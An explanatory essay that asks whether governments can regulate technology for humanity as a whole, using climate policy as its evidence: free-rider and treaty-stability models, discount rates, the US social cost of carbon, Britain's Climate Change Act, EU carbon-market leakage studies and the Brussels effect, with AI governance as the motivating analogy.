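# Can governments regulate technology for humanity as a whole? The argument from climate policy

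## What does the argument claim?

Governments regulate technology country by country. A national parliament, or in Europe the EU, decides how much a power station may emit, which drugs a company may sell and, in the last few years, what an AI developer must test or disclose. This works fairly well for most products, because the people who would suffer from a bad rule can vote out whoever wrote it. It works less well when the harm occurs abroad or forty years later.

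Many writers on artificial intelligence argue that governments will regulate dangerous AI too weakly, because each will look to its own economy and the next few years, while the harm will come later and fall on everyone. Their main example is climate change. *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement*, in the Harvard International Review, notes that more than 190 parties have joined the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, yet global temperatures continue to rise. Since governments have restrained themselves so little over carbon dioxide after more than thirty years of negotiation, these writers see little reason to expect better with a technology that is newer and harder to define.

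Restraint here means any limit that a country puts on its own emissions, weapons or technology, at some loss to itself, that also protects other countries. The incentive against restraint is national advantage, meaning the income, market share or power that a country expects to gain by regulating less than its rivals.

### Public goods and free riders

The argument uses terms from economics. A public good is a benefit that people receive whether or not they helped pay for it. A street lamp, for example, lights the pavement even for a householder who refused to contribute. A *global public good*, such as a stable climate, is a benefit that reaches every country, including those that didn't help pay for it.

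A country *free rides* when it benefits from other countries' restraint without restraining itself, much as a colleague might drink the office coffee every morning and never buy the beans.

A *collective action problem* is the situation that makes free riding tempting, because each party does best by not contributing, though all would be better off if all contributed. At a seated concert, for example, anyone who stands up sees better, whatever the others do. In the end everybody stands, and they are all less comfortable without having a better view than before. Part of the model's appeal is that it predicts a bad result even when governments, like the people at the concert, are neither unreasonable nor malicious.

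### The premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. *The harm from some technologies crosses borders and comes late.* A tonne of carbon dioxide warms the whole planet, for centuries, wherever somebody burned the fuel. An engineered virus or an AI system outside its developers' control would not stop at customs either.
2. *Governments answer to people who live in their country now.* Foreigners and the unborn have no vote, so a government that follows its voters counts only a slice of the damage.
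3. *Restraint costs the country that exercises it money or market share at once.* A factory pays more for energy, or a laboratory releases its product after a foreign competitor has released a similar one.
4. *No authority above states can compel them.* The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions, but each of its five permanent members, the United States and China among them, can veto the order.

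Therefore countries undersupply restraint: together they exercise less of it than would serve humanity as a whole, later generations included.

The argument depends on all four premises. If the harm were domestic and immediate, voters would demand protection from it, as they do from unsafe bridges. If a government answered to foreigners and to the people of 2150, it would count their losses too. If restraint cost nothing, even a selfish government would have little reason to refuse it. And if a world authority could tax states the way a state taxes a factory, each government's preferences would matter much less.

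Andrew Leigh, an economist and a minister in the Australian government, put nearly the whole argument into economists' notation in the Australian Treasury lecture *The economics of human extinction* (2026). If M is the effort somebody puts into reducing the risk of extinction, then MSB(M) > MPB(M), meaning that the marginal social benefit of a little more effort exceeds the marginal private benefit to whoever makes it. People therefore stop when more effort is no longer worthwhile for them, well before it stops being worthwhile for society. Leigh treats the probability of extinction as a function of two stocks. It rises with A, the stock of dangerous capability, and falls with D, the stock of defensive capacity. Effort can slow the growth of A or add to D. Either way, the costs are immediate and concentrated, while the benefits are delayed and spread thinly across many people.

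### How states bind themselves

States can make commitments to one another without a higher authority by making treaties, which take effect in stages. Officials negotiate a text, and a minister or head of government signs it. For most large treaties, signing does not yet oblige the state to carry out the terms. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the signatory must only refrain from defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. The state becomes bound by the terms once it has ratified the treaty, which means formally declaring its consent, and enough other states have ratified for the treaty to enter into force. A government ratifies after getting whatever approval its constitution requires. In the United States, a treaty in the constitutional sense needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. Most modern treaties also let a state leave after giving notice and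 waiting a set period, which is a year under the Paris Agreement.

Recent American practice shows how loosely treaties can bind a state. The United States signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which its sponsors describe as the first legally binding treaty on the subject, but the Senate had not approved it as of February 2025, according to the Harvard International Review. Donald Trump took the country out of the Paris Agreement in his first term and ordered a second exit when he returned to office. Even a state that stays in a "binding" treaty may not have to do much. The Paris Agreement requires its members to submit pledges on their emissions, each stronger than the last, but does not legally require them to meet those pledges.

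### Who makes the argument

Simon Chesterman, a law professor at the National University of Singapore, applies the argument to AI in Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance*. He notes that since about 2016, companies, governments and international bodies have produced many principles and guidelines for AI, while companies have released more powerful systems at an increasing pace. He gives three reasons for this mismatch. First, power over the technology has moved from public to private hands. Second, most states are wary of strict regulation because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. Third, the global processes for handling collective action problems do not work. His main example of this failure is the climate crisis.

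Chesterman's point about private power is a separate argument. By his figures, industry released all but three of the dozens of significant machine-learning models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. The US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, and Google spent as much on its subsidiary DeepMind alone. Even a government concerned purely with humanity could be outmatched by companies on that scale. His other two reasons are versions of premises already on the list, that restraint is a burden and that nobody can make the others share it. The "tragedy", for Chesterman, is that the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it, and vice versa.

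Articles from 2023 often shortened the argument by calling AI a free-rider problem. That label describes the cross-border half of the argument but not the half about time.

Philosophers who write about existential risk focus most on the long-term future. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast episode on his book of the same name, Toby Ord of Oxford defines an existential risk as a risk of destroying humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but a collapse with no recovery would also count. Nick Bostrom had described protection from existential risk as a global public good in 2013, and thought a moral case could be made for ranking it above every other. Ord's book applies the public-goods point to governments. Any country that lowers the risk lowers it for everyone, so each has a reason to wait for the others, and most of those who would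 benefit are not yet alive to contribute or complain. His favourite illustration is the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans germ weapons and has a smaller budget than a typical McDonald's restaurant.

This claim is stronger than the free-rider claim. If all countries merged under one elected government, free riding between countries would end. But its voters would still be people alive now, and it would still have to charge them for safety that mostly benefits their descendants. Leigh makes the same point in market terms, arguing that future people cannot vote, bargain, buy insurance or sue, so the group with the largest stake in survival has no way to pay for it.

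### A strong and a weak version

Writers conflate two conclusions that need different evidence. The strong version is that governments *cannot* regulate a technology for humanity as a whole, because they put national advantage first whenever restraint requires a real sacrifice. The weak version is that they find it hard and usually do too little or act late. One clear case in which rival states accepted a serious sacrifice for the common good, and kept to it, would refute the strong version but would be little evidence against the weak one, which is about what usually happens and has to be judged on all the cases.

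The four premises alone imply only the weak version. States may still cooperate even though nobody can force them to, just as neighbours can share the cost of a lamp without a policeman making them do it. The strong version also requires the premise that states cannot create an arrangement among themselves that makes restraint worthwhile for each of them.

Chesterman holds the weak version. He grants that some powers, such as the European Union and China, can regulate strictly because of their size or singleness of purpose. He proposes an international agency for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants. Failing that, he expects a crisis to make people take the problem seriously. Ord's position is less clear. He told the Future of Life Institute that slowing technological progress is extremely difficult in practice, and he recommends that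 people worried about the future not even try, which comes close to the strong version. But in the same conversation he said that better institutions for overcoming conflicts between nations are possible, and that effort should go into building them.

### Partiality, short horizons and rivalry

"Governments put their own country first" can mean several things, and most people who make the argument don't distinguish between them. In practice, some can be true without the others, and they have different remedies.

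Partiality to one's own nation is the plainest obstacle. For example, a town upstream spends too little on sewage treatment because its council ignores the harm to people across the border who drink the water. It does so even though the harm is immediate and no competitor is threatening the town's trade.

Short time horizons can do damage even when only a country's own citizens are affected. Leigh's example is pandemic preparation. Despite warnings from SARS, H1N1, MERS, Ebola and Zika, many rich countries still lacked enough protective equipment and testing capacity for their own citizens by early 2020. Ord remarks that humanity finds it hard to think more than a couple of election cycles ahead, and compares it to an adolescent who risks the rest of a long life for the sake of the next eight hours.

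There seem to be two reasons for this short-sightedness. One is that the people with most at stake have no vote. Ord told the interviewer Andy Fitch that most of the people affected by today's government decisions cannot vote, some because they are children and far more because they have not been born. He suggested reserving seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for representatives of future generations. The other reason, which the political scientist Daniel Drezner describes, is that politicians can win credit for handling a crisis but almost none for preventing one, because voters rarely ask what would have happened otherwise. Ord's reserved seats would help with the first problem but do little about the second.

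Economic rivalry is a different problem because it can deter even a government that has neither fault. A cabinet that weighed every human life equally, now and in future, might still hesitate to ban a line of AI research if the researchers would simply move to another country and carry on. Its own citizens would lose a good deal, and the world would be no safer. Ord says that if one country holds off, others might run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk. He calls this a tragedy of the commons between nations, after the shared pasture that herders ruin because each gains by adding one more animal. Leigh adds that rivalry skews what people choose to invent. Money flows to dangerous capabilities because they bring their owners profit or strategic advantage, while much of the value of a defence goes to rivals and later generations.

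Chesterman gives two of these causes as possible reasons why no major jurisdiction has banned research into general AI, meaning systems with abilities as broad as a person's. He writes that either the threat does not seem immediate or governments worry that a ban would push the work elsewhere. A government that thinks the danger is remote needs better evidence or more foresight, while one that sees the danger but fears its competitors needs some assurance about what they will do.

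Critics dispute different parts of the argument. The political scientists Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger argue that climate policy is held back by conflict within each country between the groups that would gain from it and those that would lose, rather than by free riding between countries. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, denies that the lessons of climate politics apply to AI.

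## Why does a government value restraint less than the world does?

In an invented example, ten countries of equal size share one atmosphere, and each can make one cut in its pollution. A cut costs the country that makes it $50 and prevents $200 of damage that would have fallen evenly on all ten. Each country, including the one that paid, therefore avoids $20 of damage.

When one of the ten countries cuts its emissions, it pays $50 and each of the ten gains $20. The group comes out $150 ahead, but the country that made the cut loses $30. If all ten cut, each pays $50 and gains $200, which leaves it $150 better off. But a country that abstains while the other nine cut gains $180 and pays nothing. Whatever the others do, a country is $30 better off if it abstains. So if each government considers only its own country, nobody cuts, and the ten together miss out on $1,500.

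Each minister correctly counts the benefit to her own citizens but leaves out the 90% that goes to people in other countries. The example ignores factories that move abroad to escape the cost, which would make it even less attractive for one country to cut emissions alone.

A country that bore 30% of the damage would gain $60 from a cut that cost it $50, so it would make the cut even if no other country did. But it would still undervalue restraint. It would refuse a cut that cost $100, even though the world would gain $200.

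### A treaty nobody wants to leave

The obvious remedy is a treaty in which all ten countries promise to cut. No authority above the countries can enforce it, so the treaty has to be *self-enforcing*, meaning that each member prefers to stay in, given what the others would do if it left. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), the economist Scott Barrett modelled how much such treaties can achieve. In his model, countries first choose whether to join. The members then do whatever is best for them as a group, while each outsider does what is best for itself.

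In the ten-country example, a treaty between two countries achieves nothing. Each cut would cost $50 and bring the pair only $40, so neither country cuts. With three members, each cut brings the group $60 for the same $50, so all three cut and each ends up $10 ahead. If one left, the other two would stop cutting and the one that left would lose its $10, so all three stay.

Adding a fourth member makes the treaty unstable. Each of the four gains $30, up from $10 in a treaty of three, but any one of them can leave knowing that the other three will keep cutting, since three are enough to make cutting worthwhile. The one that leaves gains $60 from their cuts and pays nothing. Members of a treaty of five or ten face the same temptation. The treaty of three holds only because one departure would end it.

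Three cuts cost $150 and produce $600 of benefit, a net gain of $450 out of a possible $1,500. The seven countries outside the treaty receive $420 of that gain.

Real countries can choose how much to cut, as they can in Barrett's own model. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published a version with ten identical countries. Each would cut pollution by 40 units on its own, by 120 as one of three treaty members, and by 400 if all ten cooperated. The treaty again stops at three members. It raises the total net benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000. The treaty therefore captures about 12% of the available gain.

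The stable treaty has three members because of the costs and benefits assumed in the example, and other assumptions produce stable treaties with anywhere from no members to every country. But Barrett found that large treaties tend to be stable when there is little to gain from them. Suppose each cut in the ten-country example cost $190 instead of $50. Cutting would then pay only if all ten countries joined, and all ten would stay because a single departure would make the others stop cutting. But the treaty would be worth only $100 in total.

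Real treaties, however, have far more than three members. Harstad (2024) notes in *On International Cooperation* that economists call this mismatch a paradox. Barrett's answer is that every country can join a treaty that requires very little. Every country then free rides by making weak promises, so the number of signatures doesn't show how much the members have given up.

Harstad also describes changes to the model that make larger treaties possible without changing what governments want. In one, countries look further ahead. A government considering whether to leave expects others to follow until the treaty is stable again, and no country that leaves can return. In the ten-country example, treaties of three, six and nine countries are then all stable. A member of the nine-country treaty gains $130. If it left, two more would follow, and the cuts made by the six remaining members would bring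 it only $120. The nine-country treaty yields $1,350, three times as much as the treaty of three.

Another change is to allow several treaties at once. Three separate treaties of three countries each would also produce nine cuts and $1,350, because a country that left its treaty would still lose its two partners' cuts.

A country that has already built wind farms can cut its emissions cheaply, so other countries press it for deeper cuts at the next negotiation. Countries expect this and invest less when a new negotiation is close. Harstad finds that this behaviour, though normally harmful, can help hold a treaty together. If one country stays out, the rest may sign only a short-term treaty in the hope that it will join next time, and everyone invests less in the meantime. The extra emissions also harm the country that stayed out, which gives it a reason to join.

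Together, these models support the weak version of the argument much better than the strong one. Purely selfish governments with no authority above them can sustain some restraint, and sometimes most of the restraint that would be best. How much they sustain depends on what each government expects the others to do after one of them leaves.

### The same countries next year

Countries decide how much to pollute every year, so they can punish one that cheats. Suppose all ten countries agree to cut pollution every year, and to stop cutting for good if any of them fails to. A country that cheats gets $180 instead of $150 in the first year, but nothing in any later year. Even a government that valued next year's dollar at only 20 cents today would keep cutting.

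The threat is hard to believe because the countries making it would be much better off forgiving a cheat and negotiating again. Once a country has cheated, the other nine can carry on without it and gain $130 a year each, or do what they threatened and gain nothing. A government that foresees this has little to fear from cheating. Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, therefore rejected the conclusion that patient countries can always sustain full cooperation. Governments do renegotiate treaties, and once they can, full cooperation may be out of reach for three or more countries. Two patient countries can still sustain it, which matters for AI if only the United States and China are close enough to the frontier to count.

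Harstad adds that a country must expect the others to notice a breach. The less likely they are to detect one, the smaller the cuts they can demand without making cheating worthwhile.

### Large countries and small ones

Unequal size helps in one respect, because a large country can gain enough from cuts to make its own and pay for others. Suppose each cut costs $50 and prevents $200 of damage worldwide. If one country bears 30% of the damage and nine small ones share the rest equally, each cut is worth $60 to the large country and about $16 to each small one. The large country therefore cuts on its own. It could also pay a small country to cut, since it would gain $60 and the small country would lose only about $34. No two of ten equal countries could make such a deal, because the payer would gain $20 from the other's cut and the other would want at least $30.

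Governments are reluctant to make such payments, however. In *Collective Action in an Asymmetric World*, Chen and Zeckhauser (2016) assume that direct payments between countries are probably politically impossible, and examine what countries do without them. Their theory comes from work on military alliances. In it, a country twice the size of an otherwise similar neighbour contributes more than twice as much, because the neighbour can rely on the larger country's contribution. They call this "cheap riding" rather than free riding because the smaller country usually contributes something.

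The pledges that governments made before the 2015 Paris climate conference match what the theory predicts. Larger countries pledged much more relative to their national income, and neither income per person nor vulnerability to climate change altered the pattern. However, this evidence concerns only promises, which a government can make without keeping them.

### Damage in fifty years

So far the benefits have arrived immediately. Now suppose the same $50 cut prevents $200 of damage fifty years from now. Economists convert a future sum into today's money with a *discount rate*, the percentage of value a sum loses for each year of delay. At 2% a year, $200 in fifty years is worth about $74 today, because $74 invested at 2% would grow to roughly $200. At 7%, it is worth about $7.

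At 2%, the cut is still worth making for the ten countries together, because it brings them $74 in benefits for $50. But each country's share shrinks to about $7. Even the large country with 30% of the damage would get back only $22, so it would no longer cut alone. At 7%, a single government ruling all ten countries would also refuse to cut. The break-even rate is just under 3%, so a difference of one or two percentage points decides whether the cut is worth making.

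A government that cares equally about everyone, born or unborn, could still use a high discount rate for two reasons. Money spent on pollution control could have gone into something else that also benefits later generations, and those generations will probably be richer than people today, so a dollar will matter less to them. Discounting future people's welfare merely because it comes later is harder to defend. In practice an official picks one number, which doesn't show the reasons behind it.

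### What a tonne of carbon costs in Washington

The United States government has repeatedly had to choose whose damage to count and how heavily to discount it. The *social cost of carbon* is the estimated money value of the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), federal agencies have used such estimates since 2008 to analyse proposed rules. A rule on power stations that would cost $30 for each tonne it prevents looks worthwhile if the estimate is $50, but not if it is $5.

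The values below are rounded and apply to a tonne emitted in 2020. They use prices from slightly different years, which makes little difference at this scale.

| Administration | Whose damage | Discount rate | Value per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | The world's | 3% | about $50 |
| Trump, first term | The United States' | 3% and 7% | about $7 and $1 |
| Biden, 2021 | The world's | 3% | $51 |
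| Biden, 2023 | The world's | 2% | $190 |
| Trump, May 2025 | The United States', unless the law requires more | That of 2003 guidance | No standard value |

Obama's officials counted worldwide damage on the grounds that emissions anywhere do harm everywhere and that the United States could not solve the problem alone. In 2017 Trump withdrew their estimates and sent agencies back to the budget office's general guidance of 2003, which focuses on costs and benefits to people in the United States. It recommends two discount rates, 3% to reflect how consumers weigh present against future spending and 7% to reflect the return on private investment.

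Counting only American damage, at a 3% discount rate, reduced the value from about $50 to about $7. Raising the rate to 7% reduced it to about $1. The first step corresponds to the ten-country example and the second to the fifty-year example, here applied by a real government to the same gas.

Biden's officials first restored the Obama figure, adjusted for inflation. The Environmental Protection Agency then raised it to $190 in 2023. The agency chose a 2% discount rate because interest rates had fallen, but it also used newer models of climate damage, so the lower rate explains only part of the increase.

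Trump's second administration went further than his first. Jeffrey Clark's *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025) told agencies that the government no longer maintained a standard value for the social cost of carbon. Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, expected that occasions to put a price on emissions would be "few to none". Agencies were to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly required it, and then to count only domestic effects unless the law demanded more. His reason, quoted from the president's order, was to "prioritize the interests of the American people". Chemnick (2025), *White House bars agencies from using social cost of carbon*, presents the loss of the $190 value as the most prominent change.

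Clark also argued that any such estimate is too uncertain to use. He cited unknowns such as future population, economic growth, technology and the right discount rate, and he questioned whether human emissions were changing the climate at all. Michael Greenstone, a University of Chicago economist who helped to introduce the measure, replied that "feelings, not facts" would now guide policy, as the journalist Lisa Friedman reported. Clark is right that the estimates, which range from $1 to $190, are uncertain. But an agency that leaves the damage out of its calculation treats it as zero, and none of the unknowns he cited makes zero the best guess.

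This history offers evidence both for and against the argument. Clark explicitly made national partiality official policy. Yet for most of the period since 2010, the world's most powerful government counted harm to foreigners in its official calculations, although no treaty required it to. A government can evidently take the world's point of view, but the American system gave it no way to make its successor do the same.

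### Do voters punish foresight?

If, as Drezner argues, voters give almost no credit for preventing a crisis, ministers may have shorter horizons than any discount rate implies. The best-known test is *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), in which Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared federal disaster spending with votes in presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 in more than 3,000 American counties. They separated relief, which arrives after a flood or drought, from preparedness, such as flood defences and training. They then tested whether a county voted more for the president's party after receiving more of either over the previous three years. They compared each county with itself over time and allowed for national swings, which removed the effect of some counties always being richer, more Republican or more prone to floods.

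Increasing disaster relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote for the president's party by about 0.8 percentage points, which works out to roughly $27,000 per extra vote. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote, and the estimates were slightly below zero.

Voters were passing up a good investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $7 of damage within one four-year election cycle and $15 in the long run. These figures are averages over past projects, so the next dollar might prevent less damage. Yet between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent about $3 billion a year on relief and only $195 million a year on preparedness. More relief went to counties that had supported the president's party, while preparedness spending showed no such pattern, as one would expect if politicians knew which kind of spending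 won votes.

Despite the paper's title, voters' failure to reward preparedness looks more like indifference to public goods than short-sightedness. Healy and Malhotra found that relief paid directly to individuals, such as farmers who had lost crops, won votes, but relief spent on shared needs such as clearing debris won none, even though it came after the disaster and everyone could see the damage. If voters forgot earlier spending or ignored the future, spending in the last year before an election should have counted for more than earlier spending, but the effects were similar. Nor did voters reward preparedness projects that began and finished within one presidential term. Preparedness money hardly ever goes directly to individuals, so the data could not show whether voters would reward it if it did.

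*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) casts doubt on the idea that voters are indifferent to prevention. In two large national surveys, clear majorities of Americans wanted more spending on it, even when that meant higher taxes or less relief, and said they would favour candidates who provided it. Many brought up prevention before the interviewers mentioned it. Because respondents may give answers that make them look sensible, the paper also examines real votes. Ballot measures on disaster prevention passed about as often as other measures.

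Both findings can be true. A ballot measure puts one question to voters, while a presidential election mixes it with dozens of others, and a levee that holds doesn't make the news. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters rarely hear about prevention, and they cite research in which state legislators underestimated how much their constituents cared about it. Whether voters are uninformed or indifferent, a sitting president gains no votes by preparing. But if they are uninformed, publicity could change his incentive without voters first having to become more far-sighted.

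### Britain's attempt to bind its successors

Some countries have passed laws to try to protect long-term policy from the next election. The UK's Climate Change Act of 2008 set a legal target for emissions in 2050 and required a series of *carbon budgets*, each a cap on the country's total emissions over five years. Parliament has to set each budget about twelve years before it starts, so the ministers who propose it will almost certainly have left office by then. An independent Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports on progress.

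Carbon Brief reports that 465 MPs voted in favour and five against. The Labour government had agreed to legislate only under heavy pressure, some of it from David Cameron, then the Conservative leader. This counts against the strong version of the argument. Britain produces about 1% of the world's emissions, so by the logic of the ten countries it should have waited for others, but its two main parties competed to commit it to cutting emissions.

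For well over a decade the law held. In 2019 a Conservative government tightened the 2050 target from an 80% cut in emissions to net zero. Britain met its first three carbon budgets, which ran from 2008 to 2022, although recession and then the pandemic made this easier. In 2022 and again in 2024, the High Court ruled that ministers' plans for meeting later budgets were unlawful, and each time the government had to write a better plan.

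Parliament passed the seventh budget on 24 June 2026, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *The Seventh Carbon Budget* (2026). It covers 2038 to 2042 and requires emissions about 87% below their 1990 level. The last reason the UK government gave for the figure was the need "to avoid climate disaster for future generations", after protection from the price shocks that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the Iran war, and benefits to the economy, health and nature. If ministers believe those claims, they could support much of the policy without any concern for foreigners or people not yet born. The UK would then be more like the country with 30% of the damage, which recovers what it spends through benefits at home.

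The cross-party agreement has since broken down. The Conservatives now promise to repeal the Act in order to "put economic growth and cheap energy first", as Murray reported in *'A reckless decision': Conservatives pledge to repeal Climate Change Act*. A repeal bill is already before the House of Commons, but it is a private member's bill, and those rarely become law without government support. A government with a majority could repeal the Act by an ordinary vote, because no British Parliament can bind a later one. While the Act stands, ministers who want to abandon its targets must say so and win that vote in public.

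A government can commit to a climate target and still move money from energy to other priorities. CIBSE Journal's *MPs approve new target to cut carbon by 87% by 2042* reports that in 2026, as Parliament was approving the new carbon target, Prime Minister Keir Starmer announced a cut in the energy department's capital budget to pay for defence.

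## Does regulating first cost a country its industry?

In the ten-country example, a country that cut alone lost $30 even without foreign competition. If foreign firms don't face the same rule, the country may also lose some of its industry to them.

A country that regulates first could lose industry in two ways. A steelmaker that has to pay for its emissions may raise its prices and lose customers to foreign mills, or it may keep its customers for now but build its next furnace abroad. Lost sales can appear within a year or two, but lost investment may take decades to show, because a furnace already paid for is usually worth running until it wears out.

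The *pollution haven hypothesis* in economics is that dirty industry will gradually move to countries with weak rules. The opposing *Porter hypothesis*, named after the Harvard economist Michael Porter, is that strict rules push firms to find savings and inventions that can more than cover the cost of complying.

### How to compute a leakage rate

*Carbon leakage* is the rise in emissions abroad when production moves away from a country that restricts emissions. The leakage rate is that rise divided by the fall in emissions at home.

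Suppose a carbon price cuts the emissions of a country's steel industry by 100,000 tonnes a year. Cleaner furnaces account for 60,000 tonnes of the cut. The other 40,000 come from lost sales, because the mills emit two tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel and now sell 20,000 tonnes less. Foreign mills make that steel instead and emit 2.5 tonnes for each tonne, so emissions abroad rise by 50,000 tonnes. The leakage rate, which is the rise abroad divided by the cut at home, is 50%. If the whole cut had come from lost sales, the rate would have been 125%, and the policy would have increased the world's emissions.

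Only the rise caused by the policy counts, and it is hard to isolate. Steelmaking has been growing in Asia for decades for reasons unrelated to European carbon prices, so a researcher has to estimate what would have happened without those prices.

### Fifty years of environmental rules

Rich countries have regulated industrial pollution since the 1970s, often more strictly than their competitors. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Dechezleprêtre and Sato reviewed studies of how such rules affected trade, jobs, factories and innovation. They found that strict rules can reduce trade and employment in the short run, but the effects are small and fall mainly on a few industries that use a lot of energy. One study of 42 countries found that a 10% increase in the gap between two countries' energy prices raised imports by only 0.2%.

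One reason is that complying was cheap. American manufacturing plants spent an average of 0.4% of their revenue on compliance in 2005, and even steelworks, refineries and paper mills spent only about 1%. Few companies would leave their customers and trained workers to save so little.

The effects were larger within the United States. Counties with dirty air face stricter federal rules than their neighbours, and in New York State those counties attracted about 63% fewer relocating plants. Greenstone, who defended the social cost of carbon against Clark, estimated that the counties under stricter rules lost about 590,000 jobs between 1972 and 1987. Some of those jobs moved to other counties, so the country lost fewer overall. But plants did move when moving was easy, so evidence from cement and steel is a poor guide to industries that can relocate more cheaply, such as software.

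Some people can also suffer large losses even when the national effect is small. After British Columbia introduced a carbon tax, total employment rose by about 2% relative to the rest of Canada, but a tax of C$10 a tonne cut jobs in basic chemicals by about 30%.

The review also found good evidence for part of the Porter hypothesis. Environmental rules lead firms to invent cleaner technology, but the savings don't usually cover the whole cost of complying. Dechezleprêtre and Sato knew of no study that had tested Porter's claim that a country could gain a lasting lead by regulating before others had to follow.

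### Europe's carbon market

The EU Emissions Trading System is the best test of a carbon price that most foreign competitors didn't face. Since 2005 it has capped the total emissions of about 12,000 power stations and factories in 31 countries. Each must hand over one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emits. Companies can buy and sell allowances, and the total number shrinks over time.

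Colmer, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change*, paired regulated French manufacturers with similar unregulated ones and compared how each had changed since 2000. Similar firms can be treated differently because the capacity threshold applies to each site rather than to the whole company. The system covers any site whose boilers and furnaces have a combined capacity of at least 20 megawatts. A company with a 25-megawatt plant and a 5-megawatt plant is therefore regulated, while a company with two 15-megawatt plants is not, though both have 30 megawatts in total.

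The regulated firms cut their emissions by 14% relative to unregulated firms in 2005–2007 and by 16% in 2008–2012. They invested in cleaner equipment rather than replacing their own production with imports, and they had no detectable loss of output or jobs.

*The joint impact of the European Union emissions trading system* (Dechezleprêtre, Nachtigall and Venmans, 2022) found a similar pattern more widely. Emissions fell by about 10% between 2005 and 2012 in the four countries with suitable data. Across all 31 countries, regulated firms had no significant loss of profits or jobs, and their revenue rose by 15%, though some of that increase could reflect higher prices rather than higher sales. Research that Dechezleprêtre and Sato cite found that regulated companies also produced 30% more low-carbon innovation than a comparison group.

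There was little sign that the EU's emissions trading system drove investment abroad. Nicolas Koch, who studied German multinationals, told Clean Energy Wire that it had not caused the vast majority of them to invest more outside the EU. The effect was particularly small in energy-intensive industries, where new plants are so expensive that moving is rarely profitable.

### What free allowances hide

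These results are less reassuring than they look, because governments gave manufacturers most of their allowances free. If an allowance costs €20, a mill that emits 100,000 tonnes a year pays €2 million when it has to buy every allowance, but only €200,000 when it receives 90,000 free. Either way, it saves €20 for each tonne it cuts, so the free allowances preserve its reason to reduce emissions while giving it much less reason to leave.

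*Why Does Emissions Trading under the EU ETS Not Affect Firms' Competitiveness* (2017) attributes the lack of harm mainly to governments issuing too many allowances, which pushed the price down, and to some firms passing the cost on to their customers. The OECD's *What are the economic and environmental effects of the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme* (2023) notes that allowances cost about €20 on average between 2005 and 2012 but later rose to around €80. It was unclear whether the earlier findings would hold at that price. The early studies show that a low carbon price did little damage when most allowances were free, but they don't show what a high price on every tonne would do.

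Newer research has found some leakage. Coster, di Giovanni and Mejean (2025), in *Firms’ Supply Chain Adaptation to Carbon Taxes*, studied French manufacturers that buy steel, glass and other products covered by the system, whether or not the manufacturers were regulated. They estimate that the system raised the share of their imports of these products that came from outside the EU from 29.7% to 34%. The shift became significant only from 2013, after the period that Colmer and colleagues studied. Wang (2025) also found that imports from emerging economies grew faster after Europe tightened its carbon policy, though the effect peaked after two years and then faded.

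Evidence from Britain suggests that compensation protects firms from real losses. The government compensates some manufacturers for the effect of carbon prices on their electricity bills. Basaglia, Isaksen and Sato (2025), in *Carbon pricing, compensation, and competitiveness*, found that compensated firms cut their output less than they would have without the payments, but also used more electricity and emitted more.

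The EU reduced its free allowances in 2021, but *Cutting Free Allocation Cuts Emissions* (Willemaers, 2025) found no short-run change in affected companies' accounts. The data could neither establish leakage nor rule it out. *The EU emissions trading system works* (2026), from the think tank Bruegel, reported on a more recent survey of over 300 regulated manufacturers. Fewer than 2% planned to move production abroad in the next five years, but 38% had already reduced output because of energy and carbon costs. The survey could not include companies that had already closed or left. Only about 40% of respondents were paying more for allowances than they gained from them.

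A harder test began in January 2026, when the EU started to phase out free allowances for the industries covered by its new border charge on carbon. The insurer Allianz estimates in *Signal without response* that free allowances have shielded more than 90% of industrial emissions from direct carbon costs. Paying for all of these allowances at current prices would cost industry 0.9% of its gross value added (roughly what it earns after paying for materials and energy). Most firms could survive a cost of that size, but it would fall heavily on the few that emit the most and can't raise their prices.

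### When other countries copy the rule

A country that regulates first may not stay alone for long. *Trading Up* (1995), by the political scientist David Vogel, describes how strict rules can spread, with California's limits on car exhaust as the main example. California sets a stricter limit than other states. Carmakers need such a large market, so they design cars that meet the limit. Once they have paid for the new designs, they have less reason to oppose the same limit elsewhere, and some reason to support it, because it would burden competitors that haven't yet adapted. Other states then adopt the rule. Vogel called this the *California effect*. He also found it across borders. German carmakers, which already built cleaner cars for the American market, supported stricter limits in Europe.

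The effect depends on a large market and on producers that stand to gain when the rule spreads. In California it also depends on a federal waiver, which American law requires before the state can set its own car standards. In 2025 Trump signed a resolution revoking the waiver for California's plan to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and the state sued.

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that the European Union can often set rules for the world without persuading any other government to adopt them. She calls this the *Brussels effect* and gives five conditions for it:

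1. The market is so large that foreign companies won't give it up.
2. Its officials have the expertise and legal power to enforce the rule.
3. The rule is stricter than those elsewhere, so a product that meets it is legal almost everywhere.
4. The rule applies to something that can't easily move away, such as consumers. A tax on investment funds fails this test because the funds can leave.
5. Companies find it cheaper or easier to make one version for the whole world than a separate one for Europe.

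For example, the EU required new phones to use a common charging port, USB-C, from the end of 2024. Apple switched the port on its new iPhones everywhere rather than make a separate model for Europe. When the EU also required Apple to allow rival app stores, Apple didn't allow them on its American customers' phones, because it could comply by using different software in Europe. Some foreign companies that already meet a European rule lobby their own governments for a similar one, so that their domestic competitors have to comply too.

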